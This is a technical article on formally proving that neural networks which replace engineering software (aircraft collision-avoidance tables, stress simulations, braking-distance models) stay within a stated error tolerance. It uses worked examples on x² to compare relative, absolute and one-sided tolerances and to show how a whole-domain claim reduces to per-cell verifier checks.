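# Formal verification of approximation error in neural networks that replace engineering software

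## Networks that replace engineering software, and what approximation error means

Engineers train a surrogate neural network to reproduce the outputs of existing software so that the network can run in its place. The software may be a lookup table, a physics simulation or an ordinary calculation routine. If the reference function f is the software's input-output behaviour and N is the trained network, formal verification of the approximation error means proving that N(x) stays within a stated tolerance of f(x) for every input x in a stated range, including inputs that were never tested.

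### Why engineers replace working software

The old software usually gives good answers but is too large for the computers people want to run it on. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which picks one of five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side) by comparing scores in a table of over 2 GB. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network small enough for older computers, with parameters that fill 2.4 MB. Memory is still limited on newer computers, and Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, give 512 MB as the memory of the latest variants of one GE Aerospace flight management computer.

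Simulations are more often replaced because they take too long to run. Airbus engineers can compute the stress in an aircraft part from the loads on it, but the computation is too slow to repeat over the flight history of each aircraft, so maintenance plans tend to assume heavy use for the whole fleet. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studies surrogates for that simulation that take in 216 loads and return 81 stresses. A runway-overrun warning similarly needs an estimate of braking distance on board during landing. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) lists memory, computing power and computing time as the obstacles to embedding the reference models that the authorities have already validated.

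A network isn't always faster, though. Looking up a number in a table takes very little time, and the first network that Julian and colleagues built took 50 times as long. They reduced this to 0.97 of the table's time only by training 45 small networks and running just one for each input.

### A right answer at every input

Most research on verifying neural networks developed around image classifiers, where error is hard to define because no program computes the correct label from the pixels. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the ground truth in such tasks as "otherwise not available given only the input". Researchers therefore mostly prove a substitute property, local robustness, which means that the network's label for a given photograph stays the same when its pixels change slightly. This property depends only on the network and not on the correct label, so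 a network that labels every photograph "cat" satisfies it.

A surrogate's error is easier to measure because f exists as code. An engineer can run f and N on any input and subtract, without needing a labelled example there. Having f as code also answers part of a standard complaint about certifying networks. Aviation standards ask developers to show that each component fulfils a complete specification, and Claviere, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object that training data amount only to a "pointwise, non-comprehensive specification". Their motivating example is the ACAS Xu network, where the objection seems to me too narrow a reading of what the table provides.

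The table is also a finite set of points, but for inputs between them the system uses the nearest grid point. The table and this rule together give an answer for every input, and they form the reference function. Christensen and colleagues describe a certification argument based on this function, with the lookup table as the formal specification.

### Measuring the error

The operational domain is the set of inputs for which the network is intended and to which claims about it apply. It is usually a box, with a minimum and maximum value for each input. European aviation guidance distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the "operational design domain" of its AI component, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for specifying both.

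At an input x in the domain, the absolute error is |N(x) − f(x)|, in the units of the output. The relative error is the absolute error divided by |f(x)|. If a surrogate is off by 50 metres on a braking distance, the relative error is 5% when the true distance is 1,000 metres and 25% when it is 200 metres. Both measures ignore whether the surrogate overestimates or underestimates, which sometimes matters more than the size of the error. An overestimate of braking distance is safer than an underestimate, so *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) requires a proof that the surrogate's output is never below the reference value.

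A deliberately trivial example will serve from here on. Let f(x) = x², let the operational domain run from x = 1 to x = 10, and let the tolerance be 5% relative error. The claim to prove is

0.95x² ≤ N(x) ≤ 1.05x² for every x from 1 to 10.

At x = 1 the network's output must lie between 0.95 and 1.05, and at x = 10 between 95 and 105. The domain starts at 1 to avoid x = 0, where computing the relative error would mean dividing by zero. The example uses squaring because anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

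The claim concerns the worst input, whereas training mostly reduces the average error. Julian and colleagues compared their first network with the table at every grid point and report a root-mean-square error of 0.923 in the scores, with a different best advisory at 2.02% of the points. On a grid of 120 million points, 2.02% is roughly 2.4 million disagreements, and the percentage doesn't show where they are or how bad they are. The worst-case error is the largest error anywhere in the domain. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022), which deals with networks that emulate the equations of an electricity grid, calls this maximum a "performance guarantee". Engineers can help reduce it during training by penalising the largest error in each batch of samples, as *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) does, but the largest error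 in a sample can still be smaller than the largest error in the domain, so certification remains a separate step in that paper.

### ReLU networks, and one that passes its test

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually just takes a weighted sum.

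Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give a small example with one input and two hidden neurons, whose output always equals its input. One way to write such a network is

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x = 3, the neurons output 3 and 0, and the network outputs 3. For x = −3, they output 0 and 3, and the network outputs −3. Changing the minus sign between the two terms to a plus makes the network compute |x|, which has a kink at zero, where one neuron switches off and the other switches on. Every ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks.

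Nine neurons are enough for a plausible surrogate of x²:

N(x) = 1 + 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3) + … + 2·ReLU(x − 9).

This network joins the points (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on up to (10, 100) with straight lines. Test it on the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and all ten errors are zero. At x = 4/3, however, the reference value is 16/9, about 1.78, and the network's output is 2, a relative error of 12.5%. A denser test doesn't help much if the engineer reports only an average, because the relative error averaged over the whole domain is about 1.6%. The network breaks the 5% tolerance for every x between about 1.06 and 1.80, and nowhere else. One more neuron repairs it:

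N(x) = 1 + 2.5·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1.5) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3) + … + 2·ReLU(x − 9).

The extra kink at 1.5 brings the worst relative error down to about 4.2%, and the claim is now true.

Checking the largest error in a dense sample would have exposed the fault in the nine-neuron network, and a network with a single input can even be tested on every possible value. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this for small networks that approximate a polynomial, checking every 32-bit number between −2 and 3, a little over two billion values. A second input would square that count. Sampling also quickly becomes less reliable as inputs are added. The bad stretch of the nine-neuron network covers 8.2% of the range of x. Suppose a network with seven inputs, the number of variables in the ACAS Xu table, had a bad region covering 8.2% of the range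 of each. That region would fill about one part in 40 million of the domain, and a million random tests would miss it about 97 times in 100. Katz and colleagues likewise argue that the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work cannot prove that a continuous network has no faults.

### What a verifier takes in and what it returns

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such questions by proof. It takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. In the simplest case, the input condition is a box, the output condition is a pair of fixed limits, and the verifier tries to determine whether the output stays between the limits for every input in the box. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a verifier as a tool that either certifies the property or returns a counterexample, a specific input at which the property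 fails. In practice, a verifier may do neither. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets a time limit for every question and also allows a tool to return "unknown".

The two-neuron network for |x| can produce all three answers. For inputs in the box from −1 to 1, the output doesn't always stay between 0 and 0.9, because x = 1 gives 1. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network. Suppose the upper limit is 1.5 instead. A quick method bounds each neuron separately, finds that both lie between 0 and 1, and adds the bounds to get an output between 0 and 2. A range like this, which is certain to contain every value a function takes over a region, is called an enclosure. This one is correct but loose, since the two neurons are never both at 1. Because it extends above 1.5, the method has neither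 a proof nor a counterexample, and the answer is "undecided". If the box is split at zero, one neuron is always 0 on each half, so the enclosure shrinks to between 0 and 1, which proves that the output stays within the limit. The procedure in *Out of the Shadows* (2025) follows this pattern on a larger scale. It encloses the outputs, searches for a counterexample if the enclosure doesn't fit within the limits, and splits the input set if the search fails too.

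Interval arithmetic can produce bounds too loose to settle whether a property holds. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban propagates a box of inputs through a toy runway-overrun network with twelve hidden neurons. The property requires one output to exceed the other, so their difference must be positive, but simple interval arithmetic bounds it between about −6,171 and 5,000. Because this range includes negative values, the analysis raises an alarm, but it doesn't establish that any input violates the property.

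A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. The competition penalizes errors heavily: a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answered "undecided" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) distinguishes complete from incomplete methods by their bounds: complete methods compute the exact smallest and largest output over a region, while incomplete methods compute a possibly wider enclosure and usually run faster. Some tools are both sound and complete, at least for some networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the description of one such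 tool, PyRAT, whose developers call its bounds sound and its method complete for ReLU networks. Even a complete tool can reach its time limit before it proves the property or finds a counterexample.

The reference function needs enclosures as well. For x between 3 and 3.1, x² lies between 9 and 9.61, because squaring is increasing on positive numbers. Engineering code rarely comes with such a simple formula. Sometimes an engineer knows only a few output values and a limit on how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz constant expresses that limit as a number L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for any two inputs x and y in the region. For f(x) = x² between 3 and 3.1, L = 6.2 works. Knowing only this L and that f(3) = 9, the engineer can conclude that f stays within 0.62 of 9 on that interval, or between 8.38 and 9.62. This enclosure is wider than the exact one, but it doesn't require a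 formula for f.

In their simplest form, a verifier's specifications pair intervals of inputs with intervals of permitted outputs, without referring to f. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of this kind for networks that replace a database index. The 5% claim about x² is not yet in this form because its limits, 0.95x² and 1.05x², vary with x.

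## Why the tolerance is usually relative, and where it cannot be

An absolute tolerance, though it looks simpler, can be needlessly strict where the function's values are large or too loose where they are small, because it permits the same error at every input. Suppose the claim about x² allowed an error of 0.05 everywhere from x = 1 to x = 10. At x = 1, where f is 1, this is 5%, as before, but at x = 10, where f is 100, it is 0.05%, which is a hundred times stricter. A tolerance of 5 would be 5% at x = 10, but at x = 1 it would let the network return anything from −4 to 6 when the right answer is 1.

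An unnecessarily strict tolerance makes the network bigger. The repaired ten-neuron network meets the 5% claim but exceeds an absolute tolerance of 0.05 somewhere on each of its ten straight pieces. To stay within 0.05 of x², a network of that kind needs 21 pieces, because none can be longer than about 0.45. To stay within 5%, it needs only 6, because each piece can run from any x to about 1.56x, so the pieces can get longer as x grows. Extra pieces take up memory, and saving memory is often the engineer's goal.

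Many engineering margins are ratios too. US and European certification rules for large aeroplanes generally require structures to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. If a surrogate never underestimates stress by more than 5%, a part whose safety factor is 1.5 when calculated from the surrogate's output has a true factor of at least 1.425, however large or small the stress is. Relative errors are also easy to track through later calculations. Multiplying the output by a constant leaves a 5% error at 5%, and cubing the output turns it into about 16%.

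### Outputs close to zero

No ReLU network of any size can meet the 5% claim if the domain of the example is extended to include x = 0. The permitted error there is 5% of 0, so N(0) must be exactly 0. A ReLU network can meet that condition, but its graph is a straight line just to the right of 0. If the line slopes upwards, it is many times larger than x² once x is small enough. If it slopes downwards, it has the wrong sign, and if it is flat, its relative error is 100%.

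A function that changes sign has the same problem inside its domain, where it crosses zero. *A variational physics-informed graph neural network for heterogeneous solid mechanics* (Yadav, Das and Annabattula, 2026) presents a network that predicts how a loaded solid deforms, and compares the resulting stresses with those from a conventional simulation. In one test, a steel plate with a small hole is under a tension of 1 megapascal. The stress around the edge of the hole ranges from about 3 megapascals to about −1, so it passes through zero. An error of 0.01 megapascals is about 0.3% of the peak stress, but the percentage grows without limit as the stress approaches zero.

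When Yadav and colleagues compute relative error point by point, they drop every point where the reference value is below 1% of the largest value in the field, to avoid what they call "artificial amplification". Applied to x² from 0 to 10, this rule would drop everything below x = 1 and leave exactly the domain of the running example. The rule seems reasonable for a summary of test results, since a few absurdly large percentages would otherwise outweigh the rest. It is a bigger problem in a proof, because the network could return anything for the dropped inputs, and a small output can still be important.

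They also report, for each field, the overall error divided by the overall size of the field. This avoids the problem near zero, but it makes the tolerance absolute, because 5% of one overall number is the same amount everywhere. Makers of measuring instruments distinguish "percent of reading" from "percent of full scale" for this reason. For x² up to x = 10, 5% of full scale is 5, the same absolute tolerance that allowed −4 at x = 1.

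### Adding a floor, or predicting the logarithm

A tolerance floor keeps the inputs near zero inside the claim. The engineer chooses a fixed amount a, in the units of the output, and requires

|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ max(a, ε·|f(x)|).

With a = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the fixed amount applies while x² is below 1, and the percentage applies above that. In general, the switch happens where |f(x)| = a/ε. Both terms equal a at that point, so the tolerance doesn't jump. At x = 0 the network may now return anything from −0.05 to 0.05, and three straight pieces are enough to meet the claim between 0 and 1.

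The value of a has to come from the application. A sensible choice is an error too small for anyone to act on, such as a change in the last digit of a display. If a is too large, the fixed tolerance applies over most of the range. With a = 2, the 5% wouldn't apply until x² passed 40, which leaves more than 60% of the range from 0 to 10 under a fixed tolerance. Some numerical libraries add the two terms instead of taking the larger one, and require |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ a + ε·|f(x)|. The sum is at most twice the larger term.

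Alternatively, the engineer can change what the network predicts. If f is always positive, a network M can learn ln f(x), and the surrogate's output is then e raised to the power M(x). A logarithm turns ratios into differences, so a percentage tolerance on f becomes a fixed tolerance on ln f:

|M(x) − ln f(x)| ≤ ln(1 + ε).

For a 5% tolerance, the right-hand side is about 0.0488. A network that meets this bound gives an output between f/1.05 and 1.05f, so it is at most 5% too high or 4.8% too low. In the running example, ln f rises from 0 to about 4.6, and the permitted error in ln f is 0.0488 throughout.

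The device that runs the network then also has to compute an exponential, and a complete proof has to cover the error in that step. The logarithm doesn't remove the problem at zero either, since ln f falls without limit as f approaches zero and is undefined for negative f. Adding a constant c before taking the logarithm helps when f can reach zero but never goes below it. If M predicts ln(f(x) + c) to within ln(1 + ε), then taking the exponential and subtracting c gives an error of at most εf(x) + εc, which is a percentage plus a fixed amount, with a = εc.

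### Airbus's "bow tie"

Ducoffe and colleagues use a mixture of fixed and percentage limits for the Airbus networks that predict stresses in an aircraft part. They start from a test input x, which is a list of loads, and let each load vary by up to 5% of its own value. For each stress, the network's output at the varied loads x′ must satisfy

|N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ 1 if |N(x)| ≤ 10,

|N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ 0.05·|N(x)| if |N(x)| > 10.

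The stresses are normalised, so these numbers have no units. They take account of safety requirements from Airbus's structure experts and are the same for every output. On a plot, the limits look like a bow tie, with a "knot" for predictions up to 10 and "wings" for larger ones.

The allowed error drops abruptly where the absolute tolerance for small predictions gives way to the relative one. It is 1 at a prediction of 10, falls to about 0.5 just above 10, and returns to 1 only at a prediction of 20.

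| Predicted stress | Bow-tie allowance | max(1, 5% of prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10.1 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 |

A prediction of 9.9 may therefore move twice as far as a prediction of 10.1, although the two stresses are practically the same. Setting the tolerance to the larger of 1 and 5% removes this step, and the fixed tolerance then applies up to 20 instead of 10. Halving the fixed tolerance to 0.5 would also remove the step. The first option is more lenient than the Airbus property between 10 and 20, while the second is stricter below 10, and the choice depends on how much error the maintenance calculations can tolerate. It could matter in practice, because the counterexamples that Ducoffe and colleagues found were mostly above 10, and the researchers themselves raise the possibility of looser limits. Some of the failures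 may lie between 10 and 20, where the step makes the property strictest, but confirming this would require a breakdown by predicted stress.

A bigger limitation is that the bow tie doesn't include the simulation. N(x) and N(x′) are both outputs of the network, so the property limits how far the output can move from the network's own prediction. This is a form of local robustness, and a network that predicted a stress of 50 for every part under every load would satisfy it. Ducoffe's later presentation of the same work, *Robustness Verification* (2024), treats stability and accuracy as separate goals and lists "Stable but not accurate" as one of the outcomes.

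Even a surrogate that reproduces the stress exactly can fail the test. Suppose a stress equals one load minus another, and the loads are 100 and 80. The stress is 20, so the bow tie allows it to move by 1. If the larger load rises by 5% and the smaller one falls by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, a move of 9. A counterexample to the bow tie is therefore not by itself evidence that the network is wrong, though structural engineers would have to judge how often loads cancel like this in a real aircraft part. Loads near zero are also a problem, because the property sets no floor on the size of their variation. Five percent of a zero load is zero, so the property never covers a small load appearing where there was none.

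A stability guarantee also gives a bound on accuracy if we know the error at the test input and a limit on how far the simulation's output can move nearby. Suppose the network predicts 100 at a test input where the simulation gives 98. The bow tie keeps the network between 95 and 105 nearby. If the engineer can also show that the simulated stress stays within 5% of 98, or between 93.1 and 102.9, then the error is at most 11.9 for all the varied loads. This guarantee is much weaker than 5%, and most of the work in proving it is bounding the simulation's output.

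### Five percent of which number?

The wings of the bow tie take their 5% from the network's output, whereas relative error takes it from the reference value. This makes a small difference even when the claim really does compare N with f. Suppose a proof shows that |N(x) − f(x)| is at most 5% of N(x), and the network returns 100. The reference value then lies between 95 and 105. If it is 95, the network is 5 too high, and 5 is 5.26% of 95. In general, a tolerance of ε relative to N guarantees only

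ε/(1 − ε)

relative to f. At 5% an engineer might not care, but at 50% the guarantee relative to f is 100%. To be sure of 5% of f, the tolerance relative to N has to be about 4.76%. With a logarithmic tolerance the question doesn't arise, because the difference between ln N and ln f has the same size whichever comes first.

There are still good reasons to define the tolerance as a percentage of N(x). In the bow tie, N(x) is known before the check begins, so the limits are fixed numbers that a verifier can use directly. Once a surrogate is in service, its output is often the only number available, so "the true value is within 5% of this reading" is more useful to a pilot than a percentage of the true value, which the pilot can't see.

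### When only one direction is dangerous

All the tolerances above treat an output that is too high much like one that is too low. For braking distance, the network must not underestimate, so the requirement is N(x) ≥ f(x). *Overestimation learning with guarantees* warns that an underestimate could be a "potentially deadly" hazard that certification authorities would not accept.

Which direction of error is dangerous depends on the quantity. The same paper lists among its applications the distance a vehicle can still travel and the greatest load a structure can carry. Overestimating either is dangerous, so the requirement must be N(x) ≤ f(x). The paper says that its method can easily be adapted to guarantee an underestimate, and that an overestimate and an underestimate together give an interval that must contain f(x).

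A one-sided requirement needs an upper limit to be useful. A surrogate that returned a braking distance of 10 kilometres for every landing would never underestimate, but it would trigger the runway-overrun warning every time. A better requirement is something like f(x) ≤ N(x) ≤ 1.1f(x), where the lower limit is for safety and the upper limit reduces false alarms.

An engineer with a proof that a network's output is within 5% of the true value can turn it into a one-sided guarantee by dividing the output by 0.95. If the true distance is 1,000 metres, the network's output lies between 950 and 1,050 metres. Dividing by 0.95 changes that range to between 1,000 and about 1,105 metres, so the result is never too low but can be about 10.5% too high. Ducoffe (2022) warns that shifting a network's outputs after training can greatly reduce their accuracy, and proposes allowing for the shift during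 training.

The bow tie is symmetric, which seems questionable for stress because an underestimate can hide wear in a part, while an overestimate mostly brings maintenance forward. The bow tie's definition has separate symbols for the lower and upper limits, so Airbus could make them unequal without changing anything else.

### Where a fixed tolerance is the right one

A percentage tolerance only makes sense if zero on the scale means "none". Five percent of 20 degrees Celsius is 1 degree, but the same temperature is about 293 kelvin, and 5% of that is nearly 15 degrees. The scores in the ACAS Xu table have the same problem, because adding 1,000 to every score would change every relative error but leave each advisory the same. The advisory also stays the same if every score is off by less than half the gap between the best score and the next best, which is a limit in the units of the score.

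Electricity grids have quantities that regularly pass through zero. The power injection at a point in the grid is generation minus demand, so it is negative where demand exceeds local generation and zero where the two balance. A 5% tolerance on a near-zero injection would allow almost no error. The operating limits are also fixed numbers. If a proof shows that the neural network never underestimates a flow by more than e, an operator can keep the network's output at least e below the limit and know that the true flow is within it. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* therefore bounds the worst underestimate in output units, and bounds the worst overestimate by reversing the sign. It leaves each application to decide how large an error is acceptable.

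How strict even a fixed tolerance is depends on which quantity the network predicts. The power-flow networks predict the square of the current in a line. An error of 0.01 in the square is an error of about 0.005 in the current when the current is 1, but the error in the current can be 0.04 when the current is 0.1. So a fixed tolerance on the square allows the largest errors in current where little current flows.

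In control, a fixed tolerance has a convenient physical meaning. Let f(x) be the rate at which a system's state x changes, so that dx/dt = f(x), and suppose a proof shows that N is within ε of f throughout some region. Then the real system behaves, inside that region, like

dx/dt = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε,

where d is a disturbance that could take any value up to ε. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* uses this reading to carry results from the network back to the real system. Every path that the real system can take is also a possible path of the network with the disturbance, so if none of the disturbed paths reaches an unsafe state, neither does the real one. For a simple case, suppose N(x) = −x and ε = 0.01. The network on its own would settle at 0, and the real system must end up within 0.01 of 0.

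A purely relative tolerance would work badly here because it would force the network to have exactly the same equilibria (states where f(x) = 0) as the real system, and controllers usually steer a system towards an equilibrium. Under the paper's method, engineers can set ε from the application's requirements or from the largest error they saw in training. If ε comes from training, it only describes how accurate the network is, and someone still has to check that this is accurate enough for the controller.

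The error of a fuel gauge is also more naturally stated in units of mass than as a percentage. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) bounds the error of a network that estimates the mass of fuel in an aircraft. The crew compare that estimate with the fuel they need to reach an airport, so an error of 50 kilograms reduces their margin by the same amount whether the tanks are full or nearly empty.

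A fixed tolerance can take different values in different parts of the domain. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* allows ε to differ between regions and between outputs. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace divides a network's input space into regions and checks that the error in each one stays below "a specified threshold". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests its polynomial networks against a fixed ε, but only on an interval 0.1 wide around the input where each network's error is largest. Over such a short interval, a percentage tolerance is often nearly constant. Between x = 3 and x = 3.1, 5% of x² rises only from 0.45 to about 0.48, so a fixed tolerance of 0.45 would keep the error within 5% and be only slightly stricter than necessary.

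## From one claim about the whole domain to many checks with fixed limits

Even with a fixed tolerance, the limits a verifier must check change with the input. To stay within 0.45 of x² between x = 3 and x = 3.1, a network's output must lie between 8.55 and 9.45 at x = 3 and between 9.16 and 10.06 at x = 3.1. Under a relative tolerance, the gap between the limits also widens as x² grows.

Standard verifiers have no way to include f in the property they check. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the usual form of the problem, in which the property concerns only the network's output. Some tools also accept properties that involve the input. Marabou, which *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies to two networks that classify anomalies, can check any linear relation between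 inputs and outputs, but x² and most engineering code are not linear.

If f were a ReLU network, the difficulty would disappear, because an engineer could join the two networks into one that outputs N(x) − 1.05f(x) and 0.95f(x) − N(x), and ask the verifier whether both outputs stay at or below zero. Katz and colleagues tried something similar with two copies of one network, to compare its outputs at neighbouring inputs. The pair has twice as many ReLU neurons as the single network, the inputs range over the whole domain, and the proof worked only for small networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same kind of question, about how several runs of a network relate to each other. A simulation or a two-gigabyte table is much harder to join to a network in this way than a second copy of a small network.

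The usual solution is to avoid giving f to the verifier. The engineer first bounds f over a small cell, using methods that need not involve neural networks, and then chooses two fixed limits strict enough that any network output between them must be close to f.

### Limits from the range of f

Suppose f is positive in a cell and stays between m and M there. Where f equals m, a relative tolerance ε allows outputs up to (1 + ε)m. Where f equals M, it requires an output of at least (1 − ε)M. An output that meets both conditions is acceptable for every value of f in between, so the local check is

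(1 − ε)M ≤ N(x) ≤ (1 + ε)m for every x in the cell.

Since f(x) ≤ M, the lower limit gives N(x) ≥ (1 − ε)M ≥ (1 − ε)f(x). Since f(x) ≥ m, the upper limit gives N(x) ≤ (1 + ε)m ≤ (1 + ε)f(x). The relative error is therefore at most ε.

The lower limit comes from M, the largest value of f, and the upper limit from m, the smallest, so it is easy to swap m and M by mistake. Between x = 3 and x = 3.1, x² runs from 9 to 9.61, so the correct limits for a 5% tolerance are about 9.13 and 9.45. Swapping m and M gives 8.55 and 10.09, and a network could then pass the check while returning 10.09 at x = 3, which is 12% too high.

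The interval from m to M must enclose every value of f, or the proof is invalid, but m and M don't have to be the exact smallest and largest values. A loose enclosure only makes the check stricter than necessary. The next section explains how to get an enclosure.

For any output to satisfy the check, the lower limit can't exceed the upper one, which means

M/m ≤ (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

At a 5% tolerance the right-hand side is about 1.105, so f may vary by roughly twice the tolerance within a cell. For x², a cell starting at x can therefore extend to at most about 1.051x. In practice it has to be shorter, because at the maximum length only a constant network is acceptable.

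The same reasoning works for the one-sided requirement on braking distance, f(x) ≤ N(x) ≤ 1.1f(x). The check becomes M ≤ N(x) ≤ 1.1m, which can be satisfied only if M/m ≤ 1.1. A surrogate with several outputs needs a pair of limits for each output. In the Airbus slides, Ducoffe combines all the pairs into one quantity, the largest amount by which any output exceeds its limits, and the proof must show that this quantity is never above zero.

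### Negative values, sign changes and the floor

When f is negative throughout a cell, multiplying f by 1 + ε lowers it instead of raising it, so the check becomes (1 + ε)M ≤ N(x) ≤ (1 − ε)m. For example, if f lies between −10 and −9.8, a 5% tolerance requires N(x) to lie between −10.29 and −9.5.

No purely relative check can succeed in a cell where f changes sign. The positive values of f require a positive output and the negative values a negative one. Splitting the cell doesn't help, since one of the pieces always contains the crossing. The tolerance floor removes this problem, and with a floor one formula covers every case. If the requirement is |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ max(a, ε|f(x)|), with ε below 1, the local check is

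M − max(a, ε|M|) ≤ N(x) ≤ m + max(a, ε|m|).

Both v − max(a, ε|v|) and v + max(a, ε|v|) increase with v, so the strictest lower limit comes from v = M and the strictest upper limit from v = m. Setting a = 0 gives back the formulas for positive and negative f, and setting ε = 0 gives M − a ≤ N(x) ≤ m + a for a purely absolute tolerance. If the running example starts at x = 0 and a is 0.05, the cell from 0 to 0.2 has m = 0 and M = 0.04, so the network must stay between −0.01 and 0.05, which a verifier can easily check.

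This rule would fail for a tolerance with an abrupt step, like Airbus's bow tie. Suppose the allowance were 1 for values of f up to 10 and 5% above that, and f ranged from 9.9 to 10.1 in some cell. The smallest value, 9.9, gives an upper limit of 10.9, but the upper limit at f = 10.1 is only 10.605. A verifier using 10.9 could therefore approve a network that violates the tolerance. To prevent this, the engineer would have to find the strictest limit over the whole range of f instead of just at its ends. This is a second reason to prefer max(a, ε|f|).

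### Limits from one known value

Suppose an engineer runs f at the centre c of a cell, gets f(c) = y, and also has a Lipschitz constant L for f in that cell. Let r be the distance from c to the farthest point of the cell. Then f can't move further than Lr from y anywhere in the cell, and two things follow for every x:

|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ |N(x) − y| + Lr

|f(x)| ≥ |y| − Lr

The first line bounds the error from above and the second bounds the reference value from below. The relative error is at most ε if the error bound is no larger than ε times the smallest possible |f|, that is, if |N(x) − y| + Lr ≤ ε(|y| − Lr). Moving the Lr terms to one side gives the check:

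|N(x) − y| ≤ ε|y| − (1 + ε)Lr.

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so the verifier only has to check whether N stays within that distance of y. The tolerance is reduced because the software's output f may differ from y by up to Lr. The factor of 1 + ε is needed because f may also have moved towards zero, where 5% is a smaller amount. No network can pass if the right-hand side is negative. Otherwise, |y| must be well above Lr, so f cannot change sign and no separate test for this is needed.

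r and L must use the same measure of distance. In a cell with five inputs that extends 0.1 from its centre in each direction, the farthest corner is 0.1 away if distance is the largest difference in any single input, but about 0.22 away in a straight line. Combining an L based on straight-line distance with r = 0.1 would make the proof wrong.

The argument doesn't depend on neural networks. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) notes this about nearly the same argument, which it uses to bound the error in a surrogate's gradient. The paper assumes a smoothness constant for the surrogate as well as for the function it approximates, and doesn't verify that a trained network satisfies the assumption. In formal verification, the verifier bounds N directly, so L has to describe only the software.

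### One cell at x = 4

At x = 4 the reference value is 16 and the 5% tolerance is 0.8. Take the cell from 3.98 to 4.02, so that r = 0.02. The slope of x² is 2x, which is at most 8.04 in this cell, so L = 8.04 and Lr is about 0.161. The check is

|N(x) − 16| ≤ 0.8 − 1.05 × 0.161 ≈ 0.63.

The verifier has to prove that N stays between 15.37 and 16.63. The exact range of x² in this cell, 15.84 to 16.16, gives limits of 15.35 and 16.63, which are hardly any better.

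With r = 0.1, L rises to 8.2 and Lr to 0.82. The right-hand side is then 0.8 − 0.861 = −0.061, so the engineer has to split the cell before running the verifier. The exact range still leaves a band, but it is only 0.001 wide. On the cell from 3.9 to 4.1, x² runs from 15.21 to 16.81, so the limits are 0.95 × 16.81 = 15.9695 and 1.05 × 15.21 = 15.9705.

The last column of the table gives the result for the ten-neuron network from the first section, which meets the 5% claim everywhere. The network's output joins the points (3, 9), (4, 16) and (5, 25) with straight lines.

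| r | Limits from the exact range | Limits from the value at x = 4 | Does the ten-neuron network pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15.35 to 16.63 | 15.37 to 16.63 | Yes, its output runs from 15.86 to 16.18 |
| 0.05 | 15.58 to 16.38 | 15.63 to 16.37 | No, its output reaches 16.45 |
| 0.1 | 15.9695 to 15.9705 | None | No |

A verifier that accepts linear relations, as Marabou does, can get much more out of the widest cell. Between 3.9 and 4.1, x² never falls below the line 8x − 16, which touches it at x = 4, and never rises above the line 8x − 15.99, which joins its values at the two ends. The check

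0.95(8x − 15.99) ≤ N(x) ≤ 1.05(8x − 16)

therefore implies the 5% claim, and at x = 4 it leaves a band about 1.6 wide instead of 0.001. The ten-neuron network passes easily. But somebody has to find two such lines for the software and prove that f stays between them, which takes more knowledge of f than two numbers do.

### From the cells back to the domain

If a set of cells covers the operational domain and every cell passes its check, the claim holds for the whole domain. Every input x in the domain lies in some cell, and the check for that cell proves that |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε|f(x)|.

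The cells must cover the whole domain without gaps, but the proof puts few other conditions on them. They may overlap or differ in size, and one cell may use the exact range of f while its neighbour uses a single known value. If a few cells never pass, the claim still holds on all the others, and the engineer knows exactly where it remains unproven.

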